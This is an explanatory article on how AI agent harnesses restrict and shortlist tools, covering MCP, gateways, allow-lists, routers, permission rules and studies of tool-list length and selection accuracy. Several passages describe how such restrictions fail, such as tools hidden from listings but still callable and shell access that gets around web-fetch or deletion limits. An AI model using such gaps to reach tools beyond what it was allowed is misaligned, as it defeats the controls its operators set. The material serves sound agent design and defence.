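# How LLM agents restrict and shortlist their tools, and how those restrictions fail

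## What decides which tools a language model can call?

A large language model reads and writes text, and other software has to act on that text to send an email or change a database record. A tool is an operation that this software makes available to the model, such as a web search or a function that updates a customer's address. An LLM agent is a system in which a model works through a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results until it finishes.

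*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026), which compares 70 publicly available agent projects, uses "agent harness" as a loose label for the part of an agent that is not the model. This software, which also goes by other names, builds the model's input, receives its tool calls and carries them out, so it controls both which tools the input lists and which calls take effect. Developers use that control in three main ways. Some fix a list of tools, or an order of preference among them, in advance. Some write an allow-list, which names the tools an agent may use and excludes everything else. Others add a router, which picks a few tools for each request.

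### How a tool call works

Every tool needs a definition. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, a definition consists of a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the arguments the tool accepts. A weather tool might require a location and accept an optional temperature unit (Celsius or Fahrenheit). The model receives only the definition and any results the tool returns, not the tool's code.

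A call then goes through four steps:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request along with the tool definitions. These become part of the text the model reads. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company's system inserts them into the system message, the block of standing instructions that accompanies a request. They take up room there and cost money, which is one reason to send fewer of them.
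2. The model answers in prose or writes a tool call, a structured piece of output that contains the tool's name and values for its arguments: `get_weather`, say, with "Paris" as the location.
3. The harness reads the call and runs the matching code.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either answers or writes another call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." For some tools, such as web search, the model's provider runs the code on its own servers, and the developer only switches the tool on. Some models can also write a short program that makes several calls, but something other than the model runs that program. OpenAI's *Programmatic tool calling* notes that an approval rule can still pause it partway through.

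A developer can therefore intervene in two places. Before the first step, the developer can choose which tool definitions go into the input. Between the second and third steps, the harness can check the call the model has written and refuse to run it. These interventions are independent, and treating them as one causes much confusion about "restricting tools".

### MCP, gateways and the catalog

A small agent may have five tools, all written by its own developer. Larger agents use tools that other people wrote and maintain, which requires a common format. The most prominent is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Under its specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), servers supply tools and data to a host, which is the application containing the model, and clients inside the host handle the connections.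 A company that makes issue-tracking software can publish one MCP server, and any agent that supports the protocol can then use its tools.

In the Model Context Protocol, a client sends `tools/list` to get a server's tool definitions and `tools/call` to have the server run one tool with particular arguments. The current specification permits a server to vary the list according to the caller's credentials, so an intern's agent may see different tools from an administrator's. It also calls for servers to implement proper access controls. In the version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July, each request is self-contained, so a client that already knows a tool's name can call it without asking for the list first. A developer who wants to withhold a tool therefore has to leave it out of the list and also refuse calls to it.

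Organizations with many MCP servers often put a gateway in front of them. Red Hat describes its gateway as a single managed entry point between agents and MCP servers that gives agents one view of all the tools behind it. Because all the traffic passes through the gateway, it is also a convenient place to enforce access rules. In March 2026, AWS announced a gateway that checks every tool request against policies kept outside the agent's own code (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

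The catalog is every tool a system could offer before any restriction applies. When a catalog merges several servers, two of them may each supply a tool named `search`, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification says tool names should be unique only within a server. The specification recommends distinguishing such tools, for example by adding a server identifier to the front of each name. Distinct names determine which code runs, but the model still has to work out which search the user's request calls for, using only the tools' names, descriptions and schemas.

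### A running example

Suppose a user asks an agent at a software company to find the issue about the login page freezing, raise its priority to urgent, and email the person who reported it. The catalog includes the following tools.

| Tool | What it does | Does the task need it? |
|---|---|---|
| `search_issues` | Searches the engineering team's issue tracker | Yes |
| `update_issue` | Edits an issue in the tracker | Yes |
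| `delete_issue` | Permanently removes an issue | No |
| `search_tickets` | Searches customer-support tickets | No |
| `search_docs` | Searches internal documents | No |
| `send_email` | Sends a message | Yes |
| `shell` | Runs any command on the agent's machine | No, though it might do the whole job |

This small catalog has most of the features that cause trouble. Three search tools have nearly the same description. The delete tool shares its server and most of its vocabulary with the edit tool that the task needs. The shell is harder to classify than any of these because it has no fixed purpose. Its capabilities depend on the machine, the network and the passwords or keys it can reach.

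### From the catalog to an executed call

In a fully equipped system the request passes through six stages.

1. The catalog holds the seven tools above and perhaps several hundred more.
2. Allow-lists and access policies reduce the catalog to the eligible scope. If the company forbids agents to delete issues, `delete_issue` drops out here.
3. A router ranks the eligible tools against the request and passes the highest-ranked few to the model. These are the shortlist.
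4. The model chooses a tool from the shortlist and fills in its arguments.
5. The harness or the gateway checks that particular call against its permission rules, and may ask a person to approve it.
6. The tool runs, and its result goes back to the model.

For the next step of the task, the process resumes at the third stage if the router makes a new shortlist, or at the fourth if it keeps the old one. Many systems skip stages. For example, an agent with a dozen tools usually doesn't need a router and can send the model all its eligible tools every time.

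Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) formalize the middle of this chain in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*. For a request *u*, the router gives each tool *t* in the pool a score *s(u, t)*. The *N* tools with the highest scores form the shortlist *S*, and a language model, the selector, returns one member of *S*. Scoring methods vary widely, but the form stays the same. In their standard setup, the pool holds at least 300 tools and the shortlist holds 10, so for any one request the selector never receives the definitions of at least 290 tools and cannot choose any of them, however capable it is.

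The order in which access rules and search are applied also matters. In a gateway policy from the integration-software company MuleSoft, the model at first receives a search tool, a tool for invoking what it finds, and any favorites the administrator has pinned. When the model searches, the gateway gets the list of tools that the caller may see and then searches only that list, so the search cannot return a tool that the access rules have removed. If the search ran over the full catalog, only a later check could exclude those tools.

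### Seeing, executing and preferring

A restriction can apply to which tools the model sees, which it may execute, or which it should try first. Visual Studio Code's *Use tools with agents*, a guide to the agent features in Microsoft's code editor, distinguishes the first two. Tool availability determines which tools the agent can choose from, and tool approval separately determines whether a specific call can run without the user's confirmation.

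An order of preference, by contrast, removes no tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several ways to operate other software. Anthropic's order is an MCP server for the service if there is one, then a shell command, then the browser, and control of the mouse and screen only when none of those applies. Anthropic puts screen control last because it is the broadest and slowest method, but it remains available, and the agent will use it for tasks that the other methods cannot handle.

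OpenAI and Anthropic both have a setting called `allowed_tools`, but it does different things. In OpenAI's interface, it limits which tools the model can call, while the full list of definitions stays in the request. In Anthropic's agent software, it approves the listed tools in advance, and unlisted tools remain available to the model. A developer who assumed that Anthropic's setting worked like OpenAI's would restrict much less than intended.

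A tool can be hidden and still callable. FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, has a search feature that replaces a server's full tool list with two tools, one for finding the original tools and one for calling them. The original tools no longer appear in the list, but a client that knows a tool's name can still call it directly. FastMCP's *Tool search* describes the feature as one that "controls discovery, not access". This is deliberate, because the feature is meant to save space and the server's authorization rules still apply. The same behavior can also occur by mistake. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a case in a server for managing computing clusters. The server left restricted tools off its list but still ran them for any client that knew their names.

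A model can also see a tool but be blocked from using it in certain ways, as with Claude Code's permission rules. A rule that denies `Bash`, the agent's shell tool, removes the tool from the model's input. A rule that denies `Bash(rm *)`, where `rm` is the command that deletes files, leaves the shell visible and blocks matching commands when the model attempts them. Anthropic stresses that the harness, not the model, enforces these rules. Written instructions influence what the model tries but don't change what the harness permits.

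Some tools have to be listed even though some calls to them will be blocked, because the decision depends on arguments that don't exist yet when the list is sent. AWS lists a tool if its policies would permit a call to it in at least some circumstances, then checks each actual call separately, including its arguments. If the policy in the running example lets the agent edit only its own team's issues, `update_issue` belongs on the list, but the gateway should still refuse an edit to another team's issue.

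### The two errors

A restriction on tools can fail by excluding a tool the task needs or by admitting an unsafe one, meaning a tool that could do harm the task never called for. An unsafe tool can get through because a rule explicitly allows it or because nobody notices what it can do.

The first error occurs when the shortlist contains no satisfactory tool. In Yeon and colleagues' framework, the selection then fails whatever the selector does. In the running example, an agent without `send_email` can find and edit the issue but can't finish the job. Yeon and colleagues also test for one form of the second error. They give each tool a privilege level, and a trial fails if the selector picks a tool above the user's level.

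Lengthening the shortlist makes it less likely to omit a tool the task needs, but can also let in unsafe tools. Suppose a router ranks the example's tools in this order: `search_issues`, `search_tickets`, `update_issue`, `delete_issue`, `search_docs`, `send_email`, `shell`. A shortlist of three excludes `delete_issue`, but the agent can't send the email. A shortlist of six includes everything the task needs, but also `delete_issue`. No length includes `send_email` without `delete_issue`, because `delete_issue` ranks higher. As long as the ranking stays the same, lengthening the shortlist only adds tools, so it can't remove an unsafe one.

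The trade-off comes from ranking tools by relevance, and an allow-list can reduce it. Relevance is a poor guide to safety; `delete_issue` ranks high because it concerns issues. If an allow-list removes it before the router runs, a shortlist of five contains all three needed tools and neither the delete tool nor the shell. But if somebody later asks the agent to delete forty duplicate issues, the same allow-list excludes the one tool the new task requires.

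Permission checks have the same problem. In Claude Code, a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, even if the allow rule is more specific. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that blocks every command for Amazon's cloud service. That rule also blocks a command that only lists stored files, even if a narrower rule allows it. Safety rules without exceptions are easy to reason about, but they will sometimes block legitimate work.

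An agent with shell access may be able to edit or delete an issue by sending a command straight to the tracker, even if neither `update_issue` nor `delete_issue` is in its input. Anthropic warns of a similar gap in Claude Code, where limits on the web-fetching tool do not prevent network access if the shell can run a download program. A developer therefore can't rule out deletions by checking that no tool has "delete" in its name, because the shell's name doesn't show what it can reach.

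## How many tools can a model choose from reliably?

Developers shorten tool lists because tool definitions use tokens and because a model may choose worse when it has more tools to choose from. The tokens are easy to count, but the loss of accuracy is harder to measure because it depends on the model, how similar the tools are, and the limits the harness sets. There is no single number of tools above which models become unreliable, and in one test some models from late 2026 did about as well with 128 tools as with 8.

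### What the definitions cost

Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and charge by the token. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gave an example that later papers often repeat. An agent connected to five MCP servers has 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. GitHub's 35 tools account for 26,000 of those tokens, and Slack's 11 tools account for 21,000. The average Slack definition is about two and a half times as long as the average GitHub one, so the number of tools is only a rough guide to how many tokens their definitions use. Anthropic had seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

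Very large tool catalogs don't fit in a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. In a test on Alibaba Cloud's tools, *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) found that a plain list overflowed the window at 752 tools. Arcade, a company that runs tool calls for other firms' agents, has about 8,200 tools in its catalog. The definitions of those tools total 1.76 million tokens, according to *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026).

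The usual remedy is tool search, in which the model looks up definitions as it needs them. Anthropic says this typically cuts the tokens used for definitions by over 85%. The reduction over a whole session is smaller because the conversation and tool results also use tokens. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in 2026, VentureBeat reported that search had reduced total token use by 47% in OpenAI's own comparison on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected.

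Shortlisting tools cuts bills by less than it cuts token counts, because providers store the tool definitions that an agent resends with every request and charge about a tenth of the normal price for them. Partee and colleagues, who work at Arcade, ran workflows in pairs, once with a static list of 100 tools and once with Arcade's search over the same 100. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running gpt-5.6-luna, search reduced input tokens by 17% but the bill by only 5.5%, which could be chance. In Claude Code, running Sonnet 5, the reductions were 40% and 22%, but the search gateway also replaced long tool results with short digests, so the shorter list explains only part of the saving.

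Search can also increase the amount of input. On brief lookups in catalogs of 8 to 37 tools, input rose by a median of 22%, because each search adds a turn in which the agent resends the conversation. In Arcade's cost model, a static list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools.

### Accuracy and list length

Two papers from 2025 did much to establish the idea that long lists make models choose badly. *RAG-MCP* showed clear degradation as the number of MCP tools grew from 1 to 11,100, and *LongFuncEval* showed accuracy falling as catalogs grew. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) summarize both in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* Both papers' results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since replaced the models of that period. *ComplexMCP* (2026) found the same tendency in a somewhat later group of models. It tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 3 Flash and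 Claude Opus 4, and success fell for several of them as the number of irrelevant tools increased.

Anthropic's November 2025 announcement also gave accuracy figures. In internal tests with large tool libraries, turning on tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 gained much less, partly because it had fewer errors to remove. Search eliminated about half of Opus 4's errors and about two-fifths of Opus 4.5's. Anthropic didn't give the number of tools or tasks, so these results don't show how many tools a model can choose from reliably.

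Anthropic's current developer guide, *Tool search tool*, says accuracy declines once 30 to 50 tools are available, and recommends using search from 10 tools upward. The guide gives the same threshold for every model it covers, from Sonnet 4.5 (2025) to Fable 5.2 (November 2026), and includes no measurements to support it, so the threshold is a rule of thumb. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (July 2026) reports some decline beyond that range. When the model was shown every tool, accuracy on the public benchmark ToolBench fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640.

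Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report the most careful measurement on recent models in *ToolBottleneckBench*. They tested 21 configurations, each a model with its provider and harness settings, on synthetic office tasks involving accounts, email, files and calendars. For each task, they kept the request, facts and correct answer the same and changed only the number of tool definitions in the input. The input always included the tools the task needed, so a router's omissions could not affect the result.

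Going from 8 tools to 128 lowered the success rate by 12.3 percentage points on average. In those runs, the harness cut the list down to the needed tools once the model had called one of them. A real harness could not do this without being told in advance which tools the task needed. When the full list remained available throughout, the success rate fell by 17.5 points.

Most of that loss came from responses hitting a token limit rather than from models choosing the wrong tool. The harness allowed 1,024 tokens per response, which for many models had to cover their reasoning as well as the tool call. With 128 tools in view, 411 runs hit the limit, 391 of them before the model had made any call. When Xu and colleagues raised the limit sixteenfold for the six configurations that hit it most often, their average loss shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7. Eight other configurations never hit the limit,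 and the effect of the longer list on them ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 2.8.

A log of such failures could easily mislead a developer. The benchmark's grader checks a run's requirements in order and records the first one the run failed to meet. It recorded 849 failures at the tool-selection step, and in every one the model had made no call. Pruning the tool list would have helped in most of these cases, but so would a larger output limit. The limit doesn't fully explain the losses, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points although it hit the limit in only 0.7% of its runs with 128 tools.

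The test's design also made the long list easier to handle than many real ones. The extra tools closely resembled the needed ones, differing only in a workspace, region or collection, but the instructions told the model that the right tools matched a label in the request. The definitions were also short, at about 430 bytes each. Xu and colleagues therefore measured the effect of list length when the right choice is clear. Their results don't show how models cope with 128 tools when several seem to fit the request.

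### Confusion among similar tools

A longer tool list is more likely to contain similar tools, but length and similarity are separate problems, because a model can confuse two similar tools even when they are the only ones in the list. Anthropic lists wrong choices and wrong arguments as the most common failures, especially between tools with similar names, like `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. In the running example, the agent has to tell three search tools apart in a list of seven.

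Even one unnecessary tool can stop a model from answering questions it would otherwise answer. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions, first with no tool and then with one that was related to the question but not needed to answer it. The share of questions the models answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Wrong calls explain little of this drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in fewer than 8% of trials, yet its answer rate fell from 99.4% to 23.4%. Adding one sentence about scope to the instructions raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 points, but it also led to some loss of tool use where the tool was needed. A limit on the number of tools wouldn't have prevented this problem, because the models had only one.

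*Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) separated the effect of a list's length from that of its entries' meaning more directly. It studied skills, which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of work, such as editing a spreadsheet. An agent at first sees only each skill's name and description, and opens the full file if the skill seems relevant. The experiment kept the same 82 tasks and their relevant skills while adding irrelevant skills to the list. With 1,000 irrelevant skills added, three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) opened 27.4% of the relevant skills, down from 73.6%. They rarely opened a wrong skill instead, and in about half of all runs they opened no skills.

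On ten of the tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the names, descriptions and file locations of the irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length, so the list stayed as long but no longer contained a thousand plausible options. The models opened 63.9% of the relevant skills, against 18.6% with the original text and 73.5% with no irrelevant skills. Replacing only the descriptions worked almost as well, though Liu and colleagues ran that variant only once per task and model. Most of the drop therefore came from the content of the descriptions. The remaining gap of about ten points may be partly due to the length of the list.

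The same models did better when they only had to choose skills. From the library with 1,000 irrelevant skills, they picked 73.9% of the relevant ones, compared with the 27.4% they opened while working on a task. They picked 98.4% when the library had no irrelevant skills, so the crowded list also made relevant skills harder to recognize. Stronger commercial models had similar trouble in a smaller check. The share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its task success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, because it often managed without the skills. These success rates may not carry over from skills to tools, because an agent can't so easily work around a missing tool if it is the only way to send an email, for example.

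A model can pick the wrong tool even when it has not overlooked the right one. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) examined 198 wrong choices by small open-weight models and measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it produces new text. In 80% of the failures, the correct tool's definition received more attention than any other candidate's, compared with 21% expected by chance. That chance rate implies that the models were choosing among only about five tools, so these failures occurred on short lists.

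Chen then tried to repair the failures. Moving the correct definition to the front of the list fixed 18% of them, repeating it fixed 17%, and artificially increasing the model's attention to it fixed 91%. The last method is useful only for diagnosis, since it requires knowing the right answer in advance, but it suggests that these models took in the correct definition and went wrong when using it to choose a tool. The poor results of the first two methods suggest that rearranging a crowded list is unlikely to fix it, but they don't count against pruning, since neither method removed the competing tools.

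### Correcting for chance

If a router shows more tools, it will include the right one more often, even if it ranks them no better than a lottery would. A high success rate on a long shortlist can therefore mean very little. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for this by comparing a router with random selection. Let *N* be the number of tools in the catalog, *R* the number relevant to the task and *K* the number shown. The probability that a random shortlist contains at least one relevant tool is

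P(random) = 1 − C(*N* − *R*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The router's score is the base-2 logarithm of its own success rate divided by P(random). A score of zero means it does no better than chance, and each additional point, or bit, means it is twice as far ahead.

If 4 of Anthropic's 58 tools are relevant, a random list of five has a 69% chance of missing all four (54/58 × 53/57 × 52/56 × 51/55 × 50/54), so it includes at least one relevant tool 31% of the time. A perfect router always includes one, so it scores log₂(1/0.31), or 1.7 bits. With 20 tools shown, a random list succeeds 83% of the time, so a perfect router scores only 0.3 bits.

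If the task needs all four tools, a random selection of 20 includes them only about 1% of the time, because 20 tools contain 4,845 sets of four and the whole catalog contains 424,270.

| Tools shown | Random list has at least one relevant tool | Perfect router's score | Random list has all four | Perfect router's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1.7 bits | about 1 in 85,000 | 16.4 bits |
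| 20 | 83% | 0.3 bits | 1.1% | 6.5 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 0 bits | 100% | 0 bits |

A router that shows 20 tools can contribute almost nothing more by the first standard, but a great deal more by the second. The first standard suits a task that any one of several tools could complete, while the second is right for a task like the running example, where the agent must find an issue, edit it and send an email.

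Repantis and colleagues use the first standard. They describe showing a full list of 58 tools as a "collapse" of selectivity, link this to the wrong choices that Anthropic reported, and advise developers to filter aggressively. Their arithmetic is correct, but it describes the router. A score of zero at 58 tools means only that nothing was filtered out; it doesn't measure how well a model chooses from the full list. They ran no agents on tool tasks and leave that test to future work.

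The companion paper, *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, comes closer to such a test. It describes a small program trained to go down a ranked list of tools and decide when to stop. The program earned a larger reward for finding the right tool on a shorter list. In a catalog of 370 functions, it showed 7.4 tools on average and included the right one 90.3% of the time. A fixed shortlist of 50 included it 90.8% of the time.

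The best shortlist length depended heavily on the quality of the ranking. With a better ranking of the same functions, the program stopped after 1.4 tools on average and included the right one 85.0% of the time, compared with 97.5% for a fixed list of five. With a poor ranking on another benchmark, it showed about 81 tools out of 100, because the scores were no use in deciding when to stop.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose from the resulting shortlists on 120 requests. When the right tool was present, the model picked it 93.1% of the time from the adaptive lists, which averaged 2.2 tools, and 87.1% of the time from a fixed five. This comparison favors the short lists because they leave out the right tool more often on difficult requests, so the requests that remain are easier. On the 78 requests where the right tool ranked first, both methods always included it, and the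 difference was much smaller, at 96.2% against 94.9%. Over all requests, the fixed five did slightly better, with 73.3% correct against 71.7%. The extra tools sometimes led the model to choose the wrong one, but leaving out the right tool caused slightly more errors.

### When the full list does as well

Arcade's paired runs provide the clearest evidence that a current model can handle a fairly long list of tools. With Codex and gpt-5.6-luna, 273 of 327 sessions succeeded with the static list of 100 tools and 276 with search. With Claude Code and Sonnet 5, 76 of 81 succeeded with the static list and 74 with search. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. The sessions involved several steps across applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, so they resemble office work more closely than a benchmark that asks for one function call. Arcade also had a commercial reason to want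 search to do better. Still, the Codex figures come from 30 workflows repeated eleven times, and the comparison could have missed a true difference of a few percentage points. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate whether it searched for tools or had all of them in its input.

Removing tools that a task doesn't need may also make little difference. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) gave agents 25 tasks and three tool servers, only one of which proved useful. When the other two were removed, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 9 tasks instead of 8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9 both times. Removing the useful server as well reduced the totals to 6 and 5, respectively. Twenty-five tasks may be too few to detect a modest benefit from the first removal.

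Whether a shorter tool list helps can depend on the tasks, even for the same model. *TRACER* (2026) tested a method that picks tools according to what the agent has done so far. On its main test, three of four models chose correctly more often when shown 5 of the 128 tools than when shown all of them, with a gain of 4.7 points for GPT-5.4. On a set of banking tasks, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list than with any version of the method, by at least 3.4 and 2.1 points respectively.

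## What do fixed tool lists and static rankings assume?

The simplest way to restrict an agent's tools is to choose them before any request arrives. A static list sends the same tool definitions to the model every time. A static ranking orders tools by preference, and a developer can turn it into a list by keeping only the top few. With either one, the agent doesn't have to search for tools, but both work only if the developer has correctly guessed which tools later tasks will need.

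### How developers choose the tools

Many tool lists are made by hand. Organizations that use Arcade choose the tools for each gateway, and Partee and colleagues report that the median gateway starts with 30 tools, under 0.4% of the catalog of about 8,200.

Other lists come from a configuration file or from the design of the agent. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, April 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Six set their full tool list at the start and keep it for the whole session. SWE-agent and OpenHands load different bundles of tools depending on their configuration, then keep them for the whole attempt. Prometheus has a separate fixed list for each stage of its work, so the stage that edits files has five file tools and the stage that checks the fix can only run commands. Codex rebuilds its list for every request to the model.

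A fixed tool list doesn't always restrict an agent much. One of the six, mini-swe-agent, has only one tool, a shell, but it can read, search, edit and run code. Another, Aider, gives the model no tools to call, because the user directs the navigation. Rombaut left out agents without readable source code, such as Claude Code, so six in 13 is not an estimate for agents in general.

Developers can also work from records of past tasks, by counting how often agents called each tool or scoring how much each contributed to the answers.

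### Copilot's 13-tool core

The coding assistant Copilot had about 40 built-in tools in Visual Studio Code, not counting any that users added through MCP. In *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* (November 2025), GitHub explained how it cut the default list to 13 based on usage statistics and performance data. The remaining tools parse the structure of a repository, read and edit files, search for context and use the terminal.

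After GitHub shortened its agent's tool list, success rates with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 2 to 5 percentage points on software-engineering benchmarks including SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench Verified. Responses also finished 400 milliseconds sooner on average. With the full list, the agent had ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and called tools it didn't need. GitHub attributes the higher success rates to the shorter list in one place and to the shorter list plus a new router in another, so it is unclear how much the shorter list contributed.

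GitHub sorted the other built-in tools into four groups, for notebooks, web interaction, workspaces and testing, and the model can open a group to use the tools in it. The results therefore support a short default list with a way to reach everything else, but they don't show that an agent could manage with 13 tools alone.

GitHub also measured tool use coverage, which is how often the right tool is already visible to the model when it needs it. Coverage was 69.0% with the default static list, 87.5% when a language model selected the tools, and 94.5% when the selection used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers.

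After such a miss in Copilot, the model usually found the right tool eventually, but the task took longer. In GitHub's example, a user asks the model to fix a bug and merge the fix into the development branch. The model often opened the search, documentation and local Git tools before it found the merge tool in another group. Each wrong group added a round trip and a small chance of failure. If the model had been unable to open the groups, it would have had to find another way to merge or give up.

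### Counting calls instead of tasks

A tool list can cover nearly all of an agent's calls and still make most of its tasks impossible. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks with 1,000 tool calls, of which 600 read files, 330 edit them and 70 merge finished changes, each in a different task. If a developer keeps only the two most frequently called tools, the list covers 93% of calls, but the agent can no longer complete the 70 tasks that need a merge.

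The problem would be much smaller if the 70 merges had all come from 7 tasks, ten in each. The list would still cover 93% of calls, but the agent could complete 93 of the 100 tasks. The developer can tell these cases apart by measuring the share of tasks that use each tool, which is 70% for merging in the first case and 7% in the second. This method more fairly ranks tools that agents call once per task, like `send_email` in the running example. But it still puts a tool near the bottom if only one task in fifty uses it, even if that task can't succeed without it.

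Usage counts also include mistaken calls, so tools that Copilot's agent called without needing them looked more important. A tool the model couldn't see has no calls, however many tasks needed it. A developer who keeps rebuilding a list from logs recorded while that list was in use will therefore tend to keep the same tools.

### Scoring tools by their contribution

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, tried to measure what tools contribute instead of how often agents call them. Their method, published in September 2026, builds a separate ranking for each type of task:

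1. The agent handles a batch of requests, and the system records the tool outputs and the agent's answers.
2. For each tool, the system removes that tool's output from the record and calculates how likely the model would be to give the same answer without it.
3. The system averages the drop in likelihood over the batch, ranks the tools by it and keeps the top *K*.

For a tool *s*, an answer *y* and a record *h*, the score is

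I(s) = L(y | h) − L(y | h without s),

where L is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. One test request asks by how much the value of an order exceeds the amount already paid. The agent needs a document search for the price, an exchange rate and a calculator, and the answer is 11.86. With the full record, Qwen2.5-7B gives each token of that answer a typical probability of about 88%. Removing the document search, which also makes the calculator fail, lowers this to 7%. Removing a web search that found nothing lowers it only to 72%.

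The score measures how much the answer depends on a tool, whether or not the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues did use correct answers to choose *K*, picking the shortest list that gave the highest accuracy on the batch.

One test involved multi-step requests to a simulated trading service, with 85 tools in the ranking. The top 20 kept their full definitions, while the rest, including `trading_login` and `withdraw_funds`, got shorter ones that didn't explain their arguments. Averaged over three runs, Qwen3-4B completed 47.5% of 40 test tasks with this ranking, 41.7% with a random ranking, and 40.8% when every tool kept its full definition. The lead over full definitions amounts to about three tasks, and one of the random rankings scored 50.0%.

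The demoted tools stayed callable because a task counted as complete only if all the calls, over several turns, led to the right final state. An agent might need a low-ranked tool only in a late turn, and removing it would have made the task impossible. For example, an agent may rarely have to log in but may be unable to trade until it does. Demotion also doesn't change permissions, so an agent that sees a shorter description of `withdraw_funds` can still withdraw funds.

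Across all four groups of tasks in this benchmark, the fitted rankings beat full definitions for all five models. Random rankings did worse than full definitions for four of the five, so shortening definitions helped only when the ranking was good. The choice of tools mattered even more on a synthetic benchmark where low-ranked tools were removed. Average accuracy across eight models was 81.9% with fitted lists, 69.4% with all 15 tools and 22.2% with random lists of the same lengths.

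The synthetic benchmark is a poor test of how well models handle long lists of tool definitions. It runs every listed tool automatically and gives the model the outputs, so a shorter list helps by removing irrelevant results. In a third benchmark, agents chose and called real tools, which is closer to normal use. The fitted lists beat the full list there for six of seven models. All the models in these main comparisons were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

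### Tools that depend on one another

Ranking tools one at a time works best if each tool's value is independent of the others, but tools often depend on each other. Partee and colleagues found that 504 of 1,181 tools in Arcade's own toolkits need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply. In the running example, `update_issue` needs an issue identifier, which the agent gets from `search_issues`, so an agent with only one of these tools can't complete the task.

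Zhang and colleagues partly allow for this by removing one tool at a time while leaving the others in place. They compared this with Shapley values, which average a tool's contribution over every possible combination of the other tools. On the synthetic benchmark, keeping only the tools with positive Shapley values gave 37.0% accuracy, while keeping all seven useful tools gave 79.5%. A tool that is useful only alongside certain others appears worthless in the many combinations that lack them, which lowers its average.

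Removing several tools together can still do more damage than their separate scores suggest. Let *r* be the number of tools removed and *β* the most that the presence of one tool can change another's contribution. Zhang and colleagues prove that the top-ranked list falls short of the best list of the same length by at most

r(r − 1)β.

If the tools are independent, *β* is zero and the ranking gives the best possible list. Cutting 15 tools to 3 removes 12, so the list could fall short of the best one by up to 132*β*, which is a weak guarantee unless the tools barely interact. The result also measures only how well the tool outputs support the recorded answers, so a list that scores well could still produce wrong answers to new requests.

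### One order for every task

A single ranking puts the tools in the same order for every kind of task. Zhang and colleagues compared separate rankings for the ten task types in their synthetic benchmark with one ranking that pooled them all. With the pooled ranking, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 74.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 65.5% to 57.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Sorting the requests into ten random groups did no better than pooling them, so the benefit of separate rankings came from grouping requests that use the same tools. The pooled ranking still beat the full tool list, which gave 69.6% and 50.9% respectively.

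Using 20 groups instead of 10 lowered the score by less than a point. A developer who isn't sure whether two kinds of task belong together should therefore give them separate lists. Real requests may be harder to sort than these, which came from templates.

Rankings carried over fairly well between models. In the multi-step benchmark, Zhang and colleagues fitted rankings with one model and used them with another, in six combinations. Five combinations scored 1.3 to 6.1 points higher than full definitions, and the sixth made no difference.

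### When the work or the catalog changes

Even separate lists for each kind of task assume that future work will resemble the past. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports how Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, used its tools on work such as producing documents, comparing products and judging whether a research paper could be reproduced. About half of its calls (50.4%) handed work to another agent, and 22.1% fetched web pages. A list built from these counts would rank web fetching highly, whereas GitHub left its web tools out of Copilot's core. Both could be right, because Copilot's benchmarks were programming tasks.

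*GenericAgent* also describes an agent that completed all five long test tasks with nine general tools. Claude Code completed them too, but used almost three times as many tokens. GenericAgent's developers picked the nine tools to cover what their test tasks most often required, so the tasks suited the list. One of the tools runs code, which makes the list much less restrictive than its length suggests.

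Tool catalogs also change. Partee and colleagues say Arcade's can change daily, as providers add and alter tools and organizations register their own. A new tool has no record of use, so it starts at the bottom of any ranking based on past calls, even if it is better than the tool it replaces.

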